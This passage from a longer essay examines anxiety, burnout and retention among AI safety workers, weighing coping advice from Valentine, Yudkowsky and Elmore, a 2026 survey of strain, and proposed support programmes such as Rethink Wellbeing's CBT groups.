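Valentine, who had been involved with CFAR, thought Yudkowsky's announcement had made an unhealthy game more exciting. In "Here's the exit", posted on LessWrong on 21 November 2022, he argued that many readers were using fear of AI to avoid some older pain. In his account, thinking hard about AI distracts them from the pain and becomes a habit, as drinking does for an alcoholic. The pain remains, but they mistake it for fear of AI, which gives them more to think about. He thought their arguments might be perfectly correct, but that they weren't using them to find out what is true.

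Valentine offered a test. If a person's heart is racing but her survival doesn't depend on what she does in the next few minutes, she isn't perceiving her situation accurately. He advised her to pause when thoughts of AI come up, notice her body for a few seconds, and then carry on with what she was doing. Over time she would learn to feel the fear without trying to escape it. Valentine said he was writing for people who wanted a way out of the panic. He had come close to severe depression and suicide during his worst period, around 2015 and 2016.

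He insisted that he wasn't denying the risk from AI. But he told anxious readers that they were hallucinating and couldn't meaningfully help with the real problem until they were "sober".

Some readers recognised themselves in the post, and one wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive, but he disliked the all-or-nothing framing. He thought people who were still coming to terms with their emotions had done almost all the good work in history. He also warned that the advice to "process your trauma first" could take over someone's life just as completely as AI risk.

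The commenter gjm would have found the post very valuable if it had claimed only that *some* people fear AI for reasons unconnected with AI. Another reader said they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. A third noticed that if someone looked inward and found no hidden pain, Valentine could answer that their thoughts were hiding it. If so, nothing a reader reports could count against the theory. Valentine replied that he had taken this criticism seriously but disagreed with some of it.

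The most useful objection was a puzzle about someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless she finds the door's five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second would take nearly 28 hours. No single minute decides whether she lives, but she still has good reason to hurry. Another reader answered that panic wouldn't help her, because she needs to work through the codes steadily. Both points seem right. Valentine's test can show that a racing heart doesn't help, but not that the danger is imaginary or that there is time to spare.

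One commenter suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", to see which made more progress. It would be a good experiment, but nobody seems to have run it.

### Deciding to stay sane

Valentine wanted frightened people to pay more attention to their feelings. Yudkowsky took almost the opposite approach in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in December 2025. He would rather think about the danger than about how it makes him feel. When journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he says that he strongly dislikes drama and remembers that it's not about him. As a fiction writer, he thinks a character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché.

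His third method is simply to decide to stay sane. He thinks the mind uses some of its expectations about its own behaviour as plans, so people who keep telling themselves that it would be natural to fall apart become more likely to do so. He sometimes gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting the picture turn into movement. He regards this as changing a plan, not as believing something false because it is useful. He defends deliberate calm against the charge of self-deception in the same way, because he leaves his forecast alone and changes only what he intends to do.

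Yudkowsky doubted his methods would work for more than a few other people, and said medication might do more for someone whose problem is a neurotransmitter shortage. But Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the post, said similar remarks had already helped him realise he could choose to be less melodramatic.

Kaj Sotala argued that people who find meaning in leaving a mark on the world may have no idea how to respond sanely to its ending, so avoiding obviously mad responses isn't enough for them. Another commenter worried that contempt for drama can become a way to avoid upsetting information. A journalist who asks how Yudkowsky is coping may be offering him a chance to explain the danger, and he would waste it by assuming the journalist only wanted a character sketch.

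One reader, Cole, had been sleeping badly and didn't know why until his girlfriend suggested that reading Ord's *The Precipice* before bed might be the cause. He stopped reading it and slept well again.

### Settling in for a long war

*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an EA Forum essay published some years after Karnofsky's, advises readers in its full title to "settle in for the long war". Its author is almost certainly Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The writer describes setting the group's strategy and defending it to impatient supporters.

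Elmore thinks people who always keep the danger in mind are often trying to fight it psychically, as if refusing to live normally could hold it off. Their allies then mistake this urgency for seriousness. Some people who come to PauseAI US become frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video that might go viral, because one person can make it in days, although its expected effect is low. They tell Elmore she isn't taking the problem seriously because her strategy needs three to six years.

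She suspects that many people repeat "three years" to themselves because it limits how long they have to keep going, since they expect to have either succeeded or died by then. Some become so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying, which she calls awful. She wants PauseAI US to be a place where people live good lives, each contribute a small part, and don't feel that they must save the world alone.

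One commenter asked whether this meant giving up on the worlds with the shortest timelines. The reply was that many people who say they are working on those worlds may only be panicking, and talking themselves out of real work because it would take too long. The second part of the reply was that if nothing could work within three years, people should do things that take longer. That is true, but the commenter's objection matters only if something *could* work within three years, as Jurkovic believes.

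Elmore gives a better answer in the essay, where she says her strategy should produce benefits throughout. Suppose a campaign takes six years, and AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five, with the same risk each year. If all the benefit came at the end, the campaign would keep about 44% of its value. If an equal share came at the end of each year, it would keep about 63%. A long campaign that wins smaller victories along the way therefore still helps if AI arrives early, though less than a project designed to finish in one year.

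Her calm doesn't depend on thinking the risk is small or far off. Elmore (2024) wrote in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe seemed more than enough to justify a pause. She also thought there was a real possibility that advanced AI would turn out fine without any intervention. A campaigner whose case needs only a 5% risk has less reason to keep raising her estimate of doom, and less to retract if no catastrophe happens by 2028.

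Elmore doesn't think that calm people have to be gentle. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira lists the people Elmore accuses of selling out the cause, including Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and himself. In June 2026 Elmore wrote that people will have to deal with the threat of AI forever. If she is right, no final sprint will end the work, so a sustainable pace matters even more. But public accusations could make her side of the field a more stressful place to work, despite what she says about panic.

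### When calm misleads

A leader's calm can mislead because other people treat it as evidence. According to *Feelings about the end of the world*, many in the effective altruism community think there is a real chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade or two, but they mostly discuss it in terms of probabilities and threat models. One reason is that they don't want to sound extreme or crazy. If everyone hides their fear, a newcomer may conclude that they don't believe their own forecasts.

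Reassurance can also go further than its argument supports. *You will be OK* argues that if there is a chance *X* of doom that a person can't control, it is best to focus on the remaining 1 − *X*. A generation of Americans and Russians lived this way under the threat of nuclear war. This is sensible advice about where to direct attention, but the essay leaves aside how large *X* is, and its title is a safe promise only if *X* is small. The advice also suits a safety researcher's time off better than her work, which is to reduce *X*.

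But fear isn't a reliable guide either. A reader of Valentine's post worried that they weren't frightened enough, and wondered whether this meant they didn't really believe in the danger. When they pictured the end of the world, they felt something like calm, meditative sadness. Elmore noticed the opposite problem after she moved into AI safety. She wrote that thinking about AI's abilities every day makes it easy to become more and more convinced that doom is close and almost certain.

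*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a parent who doubts that his daughter will have an adolescence, treats what to believe and what to feel as separate questions. Leaders could do the same in public. A director who tells her staff that she sees a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2035, and then goes home at six, gives them an example of how to live with that forecast, and they don't have to guess it from her expression. Yudkowsky's short answers to journalists don't include a probability, and a reader who knew nothing else about him might think he wasn't very worried.

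The same separation helps address the charge that Valentine treated a correct belief as a symptom. A woman may be afraid of AI because of something that happened in her childhood, and AI may still be dangerous. She can get help with the fear while she or someone else checks the argument. Valentine's mistake was to make one wait for the other.

Alarm has its own risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a 2026 attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of how a technical community focused on extinction had sounded the alarm. One attack is weak evidence for that, because many people heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. In 2022, Yudkowsky had asked himself whether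 plain speech might drive fools to desperation. He answered that he had spent years trying not to panic people, and that it hadn't particularly worked.

### What leaders do

Staff also see how their leaders behave. When OpenAI's executives reportedly planned to work through the company's week off in 2025, an ambitious employee could reasonably have concluded that people who hoped to run the company weren't supposed to rest. Salamon had also sometimes heard of managers using the emergency to excuse bad working conditions, and an essay about staying calm would not have made those jobs easier.

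Leaders' words may still help in some groups. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post thought that in a community where people feel good about going to pieces together, a respected leader recommending against it could help some of them. Arnold's experience fits this, but he is one person, and he was already looking for ways to be less dramatic.

No study seems to have tested whether leaders' example matters more than their advice in AI safety organisations. Researchers could compare directors' hours with those of their staff, or check whether people sleep worse when their managers are under strain. They would have to allow for shared deadlines, which can exhaust both a director and her team even if neither copies the other.

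Readers could take Yudkowsky's example as support for either overwork or rest. He burned himself out on purpose and says it was worth it, but he also told thousands of readers that he was easing off because nobody can fight at full strength all the time. An admirer who wants to work through the weekend will probably remember the first part.

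## The 2026 survey of strain and the support proposed in response

Much of the argument about pace rests on what a few people have noticed in themselves and their friends. In 2026, Spencer Greenberg's organisation Clearer Thinking, which makes free psychological tests and tools, tried to collect more systematic evidence. It asked people who work on AI risk, animal suffering and other large problems how the work affects them. In July, Greenberg discussed the answers with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

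Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people did not finish the survey. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

### Strained but still working

Trouble switching off after work was the most common problem, reported by 68% of respondents. Imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, came next at 60%, followed by burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) and fear of death (22%) were less common. The median respondent picked six problems from the list. Of all respondents, 52% said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

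Very few respondents showed signs of generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this odd, given that so many had thought about leaving. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a lot without meeting the criteria for either disorder. One respondent said that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so they almost never feel they have done enough for the day.

Burnout means different things to different people, so the 59% probably mixes mild cases with severe ones.

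### Who chose to answer

Rodriguez (2026) puts the sample at about 80 people, so each percentage would be uncertain by about ten points either way even if Clearer Thinking had drawn the sample at random. Instead, it posted an open invitation to a survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, and people who have struggled have more reason to spend 15 minutes on that than people who feel fine. If people who had burned out were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of one in three would appear as 60% in the survey. If they were only twice as likely, the true rate would be about 42%.

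The survey could also understate strain. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left the work, but those who left exhausted may no longer read the forum where the invitation appeared.

The mix of cause areas is a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI timelines. The invitation covered climate change, global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for each. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2027 and a campaigner who watches footage from factory farms could both have ticked "guilt". The results can't show whether people with short timelines, or people who work the longest hours, are under more strain than their colleagues.

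One reader, Halle, asked how the figures compared with other industries. The survey had no comparison group, so the closest available comparison is with figures for Australian workers from TELUS Health (2026), a company that sells health services to employers. It reports that 32% feel isolated, 28% feel depressed, 35% feel anxious and 32% say their mental health is hurting their productivity. The first two figures are almost the same as Greenberg's, but his are much higher for anxiety and lost effectiveness. The questions were worded too differently to support a closer comparison.

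A couple of respondents also complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health. Some had felt less hopeless or anxious once they began doing something about the problem. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* cites a larger and more representative source, the 2022 survey of the effective altruism community, in which most people said their involvement had a neutral or good effect on their mental health. That survey has its own bias, because people who left after bad experiences were less likely to fill it in. The two results are compatible, since someone can find her work stressful and still be better off for having it.

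### Fear, guilt and the imagined dial

Greenberg thinks, as one of Salamon's readers did, that fear suits brief dangers but does harm when it lasts too long. It prepares the body for drastic action while disrupting ordinary functions such as digestion.

Like the rower who replied to Lambert, he points out that even athletes who care only about winning at the Olympics build rest into their training.

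People often keep themselves on alert by following the news. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and remains terrified of it, even though facing a fear usually weakens it. The friend checks the forecast constantly and cancels if the weather looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for someone who keeps checking the weather. Greenberg thinks people who read every announcement about AI are doing something similar, and guesses that at least 97% of the time they are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He gets his own news from a service that sends one story a day. People in AI need more than that, but he suggests they choose a few trusted sources and let themselves ignore the rest.

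Rodriguez acknowledged that AI, unlike flying, may not be safe, but said that constant checking doesn't make anyone safer from AI either.

Guilt is hard to give up because it often works. Greenberg takes the term "dirty fuel" for harsh self-criticism from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Many high achievers get results from it, but it harms them psychologically, and some eventually burn out. A person who has always finished things by berating herself will reasonably fear that she would stop finishing them if she were kinder to herself. Greenberg therefore suggests trying curiosity, a collaborator or a reward as the motive on small tasks first, to see whether the work still gets done.

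Rodriguez found that her guilt came partly from wanting other people to admire how hard she worked, not only from wanting to help the world. She also described having to grieve for the part of herself that thought she should work 80-hour weeks, because it conflicted with the part that wanted to be a mother.

Rodriguez was still drawn to the idea that intense fear is the right response to enormous danger. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. He asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, and to say where she would set it. Burns devised the question because patients sometimes resisted therapists they suspected of wanting to turn their feelings down to zero. Rodriguez said at once that she would turn her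 fear down a long way, though not to zero.

The dial helps because it separates how great the danger is from how much fear is useful. But it only shows how much fear a person would choose, and she could be wrong about how much helps her work best.

### The formula for value produced

Greenberg also offers a formula from *The 12 Levers*, a self-improvement book he wrote with the psychologist Jeremy Stevenson, which came out on the day of the podcast:

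value produced = time × efficiency × importance.

Time is the hours a person works, efficiency is how much she produces in each hour, and importance is how much the result matters by her own values. Greenberg says many productive people try to add hours because that is simplest, although for them it is often the worst way to get more done. He admits to doing this himself.

By this formula, a 42% fall in efficiency would cancel the gain from working 60 hours a week instead of 35. But the evidence on hours and recovery suggests that the factors aren't independent, and the formula leaves out how this year's hours affect next year's. It also assumes that importance is never negative, but Schmied thinks safety work may do harm.

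Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were more likely to name that method as the most helpful than users of other methods were to name theirs. Respondents advised newcomers to choose a pace they could sustain, keep friends outside the field, and act on early signs such as poor sleep or fading motivation instead of waiting for a collapse. The survey didn't test any of this advice.

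### What Hazell wants the field to pay for

In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who says he is anxious about AI, used the survey to argue that AI safety should do more to support the people already working in it. He didn't claim to know what would help, and mostly wanted others to suggest ideas. But since strain seemed much more common than clinical illness, he suspected that much of the remedy was to change the field's norms, and he wanted people to give less social credit for being hardcore.

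He also proposed a vetted network of therapists who already understand AI safety. Greenberg's interview contains a good reason for such a network. In a standard CBT exercise, a client weighs the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This can help someone who thinks a friend dislikes her because he hasn't replied to a message, but it is much less useful to a researcher who has weighed the evidence about AI for years and concluded that the danger is real.

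Hazell's other suggestions were regular peer support groups, a version of existing group therapy programmes for AI safety workers, training for managers, and generous mental health benefits. He encouraged organisations to request funding for such support in their grant applications. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* similarly argues for structured therapy before people are in trouble, along with several other services, and includes a guess that all of it would cost about $300,000.

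A reader from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people responsible for similar problems at different companies compared what they were seeing. The meetings were for technical work and needed no therapists, but the reader felt less alone with the problems afterwards.

Hazell used Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much work would be lost if nothing were done. The estimate, which is very rough, was 6–7% of the AI safety workforce's output, with an 80% interval of about 3–13%. Hazell had only skimmed the model's report, but he thought the conclusion reasonable and guessed that the true loss was larger. If 52% of the whole field would report at least moderate harm, as respondents did, and nobody else lost any output, a 6.5% loss would mean that those people were producing about an eighth less than they could, on average. That is believable,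 but nobody measured anyone's output.

After some "fake math", Hazell guessed that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, to recover one percentage point. According to a 2025 estimate, about 1,100 people work full-time at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. One percent of that is 11 people, who might cost about $2.2 million a year at $200,000 each. The lower end of Hazell's range therefore looks reasonable, but the upper end requires a larger workforce, a benefit that lasts for years, or workers worth several times what they cost.

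Another reader objected that the 6–7% could not all be recovered. The belief that the stakes are enormous makes people anxious, but it also brings them into the field and makes them work hard. An intervention that reduced the anxiety by weakening the belief could lose more output than it gained. This is less of a worry for manager training or better benefits, which don't affect the belief.

### Catastrophe, hopelessness or short contracts

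The best remedy depends on the cause, and people who have written about strain in AI safety disagree about what that is.

Some writers attribute the strain to the subject of the work. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, says the problems it describes arise because AI safety is not an ordinary field to work in. *Knowing too much alone* compares AI safety workers with climate scientists, whose distress grows as the evidence accumulates while few people around them know how to respond. Its author admits that this is an argument by analogy and knows of no study of AI safety workers.

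A second explanation is lack of hope. An essay on the EA Forum argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from working on something one doesn't expect to succeed, rather than from overwork. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem. To tell whether hopelessness is a cause of depression or a symptom, the essay suggests looking at how widely it extends. People who feel hopeless about most plans, including those unrelated to AI, are probably depressed for some other reason, while those who feel hopeless only about their research may need a different project more than a holiday.

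This resembles Salamon's account of burnout, in which people can no longer make themselves work after too many of their efforts fail. But it can't explain most of what respondents told Clearer Thinking. While 59% reported burnout, only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those who reported burnout reported neither.

Zsolt Kelly Bene, who doesn't work in AI safety, proposed a third explanation in reply to Hazell. He thought the field might simply have reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure office job, with long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. To make the point he set the survey beside figures for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, which an AI model had found for him:

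| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24–27% had symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
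| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

Few of the survey's questions match those asked of academics. The academic questions on anxiety and loneliness use a stricter threshold, so academics may be worse off than the table suggests. The comparison still makes it hard to assume that the threat of extinction explains the survey's results, because people who study medieval trade or plant cells seem to have many of the same problems.

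Kelly Bene also argued for distrusting the more dramatic explanation because it flatters the people who offer it. It is more pleasant to attribute exhaustion to worry about the fate of humanity than to a vague manager and a contract that ends in March. If the causes are ordinary, the field can learn from places that have studied them for decades.

Another commenter replied that the comparison proved the opposite. Academia is notorious for poor pay, job insecurity, and too many PhDs for the available jobs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are just as distressed, something else must be distressing them. Academia has also failed to solve its crisis despite knowing about it for decades, so it may have few remedies to offer.

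Kelly Bene accepted the last point but not the premise about secure jobs. He cited a projection that AI safety programmes would offer 2,000–2,500 research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time jobs in the 2025 count. He acknowledged that the comparison needs adjusting because fellowships are short. If each lasts three months, they add up to 500–625 years of work, which is still roughly half as much as the permanent organisations provide.

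He also cited figures from MATS, a research fellowship that followed one group of 18 fellows after their extensions ended. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were studying for PhDs, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS says about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety, but Kelly Bene suspects that many of them are moving between temporary positions. Postdoctoral researchers usually have to find new funding every year or so, while fellows may have to every few months.

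He concluded only that similar rates of distress are weak evidence for a special burden, not that the burden doesn't exist. That seems right. High stakes and job insecurity could easily reinforce each other, since someone who believes the stakes are enormous and must reapply for her job in ten weeks has two reasons to work on Sunday. A useful study would compare people in AI safety who have permanent jobs with those on short grants. If both groups slept equally badly, insecurity would look less important. Meanwhile, funders can remove some of the strain by giving two-year grants instead of six-month ones, without settling the question.

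### The claimed gain of four to eight hours a week

Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit founded in 2023, already runs a group programme similar to the one Hazell wanted. Its operations lead, Cat, told him that the programme could raise productivity by 4–8 hours a week. If that is true, funding it would be a very good use of a small grant.

Participants meet online in groups of five or six for eight weeks. A trained volunteer leads each session, and participants work through a CBT workbook between sessions. According to Rethink Wellbeing (2026), the program takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can afford, which can be nothing.

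The original study, described by Rethink Wellbeing (2023), compared 42 people's answers before and after the programme and reported a gain of 5–9 productive hours a week. Average working time rose from 23 to 28 hours a week. Participants also said that mental health problems interfered less with their work, which the organisation counted as a further 3.6 hours. So less than 60% of the gain is extra hours at work, and the rest is based on participants' own estimates of how well they were working.

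Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists' Impact* (2024) reports a similar result from a second round, a gain of about eight hours a week. This time only 2.7 of those hours were extra hours worked, and the other 5.2 came from participants feeling about 19% more productive. Of the 59 people who started, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the later questionnaire, so the analysis covers the other 48. If those 11 people gained nothing, the average gain for all 59 falls to about 6.4 hours.

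Neither study had a control group, which is a serious weakness. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later even without it. The programme also advertised higher productivity, which might have encouraged participants to notice or report an increase. Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged in 2023 that the programme might not have caused the improvement, and planned a randomised trial for 2024.

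The trial Rethink Wellbeing registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, wasn't randomised. The plan was for about 150 people to choose among four versions of the programme. One had nine group sessions, one had only three, one replaced the group with a partner, and one replaced CBT with a therapy that treats conflicting motives as parts of the self. Because everyone would get some version, the trial can suggest whether a cheaper version does about as well as the original, but not whether people would have recovered without the programme. The organisation now says it has replicated its results for a third year running. Repeating a before-and-after comparison shows that participants reliably report feeling better, but it doesn't show why.

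The average of 23 hours suggests that many participants worked part-time or were struggling to work at all, and about a third of past participants were students. People in that position may be able to add eight hours. Someone at an AI safety organisation who already works 55 hours a week probably can't, and would do better to judge the programme by its effect on her sleep.

The programme could still be well worth trying. It takes about 40 hours, so a participant who gained only one hour a week, an eighth of the larger claim, would recover her time in 40 weeks. CBT also has a good record of treating anxiety and depression in general, which makes the improvement in mood easier to believe than the exact number of hours.

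### Help that few people ask for

A professional coach who has spent a decade around effective altruism told Hazell that the field already has enough coaches and therapists. One directory lists 80. In nearly five years, outside conferences, the coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community and taken on fewer than half as clients.

By contrast, more than 350 people applied for Rethink Wellbeing's programme in 2023, after little advertising. The programme was cheap or free, which may explain some of the difference. People may also prefer groups. In a survey the organisation cites, more than 60% of respondents wanted support from peers, and 74% said their needs were unmet or only partly met. The coach also admitted to running a low-pressure business, so receiving few enquiries is weak evidence about demand in general.

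Hazell had looked for a therapist himself and found the existing directories of little help, which suggests that the shortage may be of good matches rather than therapists. Before anyone pays for a new network, it would be worth asking the listed therapists how many clients they have, and asking people who looked at the directories why they didn't call.

### After people join

A few days after Hazell's post, a university organiser who had spent the summer at the Generator Residency wrote about what happens to people after they are recruited into AI safety. *AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes the residency as a new three-month programme in Berkeley that prepares people early in their careers for non-research jobs. It takes place at Constellation, an office that many AI safety organisations share.

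The organiser complained that the field measures how people enter it but not how long they stay. Programmes count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, but someone can succeed on all three and leave six months later because her manager was bad or her partner hated the new city. As a hypothetical example, 30 recruits who stay for two years on average provide 60 years of work. Keeping each of them for another six months would add 15 years, as much as recruiting seven or eight more people.

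One resident arrived with good connections in the field and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. The organiser didn't think workload alone explained it. The resident already found it hard to keep work out of private life, and in Berkeley colleagues discussed AI over lunch, housemates worked on it and people talked about it again at evening events. A senior programme manager similarly suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about the job.

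Other problems were more mundane. Several residents were surprised that senior people they worked with gave unclear instructions and let things slip unless they were urgent. The organiser suspects that a field built around high stakes rewards people who excel in emergencies and comes to look down on setting clear expectations and following through reliably. A junior employee may then spend a week unsure what her manager wants, a problem that meditation can't fix but that a ten-minute conversation with her manager could have prevented.

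Experienced recruits may be the first to notice poor management, because someone who has spent ten years in a good newsroom or law firm knows what competent management looks like. They also have more to lose by leaving a well-run workplace. They may be put off, too, by a community whose members share houses, vocabulary and gestures. The organiser says one colleague had picked up so many mannerisms that another person could tell whom he had been spending time with.

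The organiser acknowledges that these observations, from one summer in an intense place, prove little. The next step was to be a set of interviews in autumn 2026, run through SPAR, a programme that pairs mentors with people who want to try AI safety work. The plan was to ask workers how the field had changed their relationships with partners, parents, old friends and former colleagues, and to interview those people too where possible. A parent may accept that AI is dangerous and still think dropping out of university is a mistake. An old friend can say whether someone has become harder to talk to, unlike colleagues who didn't know her before.

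About twenty interviews won't show how common any of this is. People who have fallen out with their families are also the least likely to pass on a phone number, so the interviews could miss the worst cases. The organiser promised to reconsider if the first ten interviews suggested that most relationships were fine.
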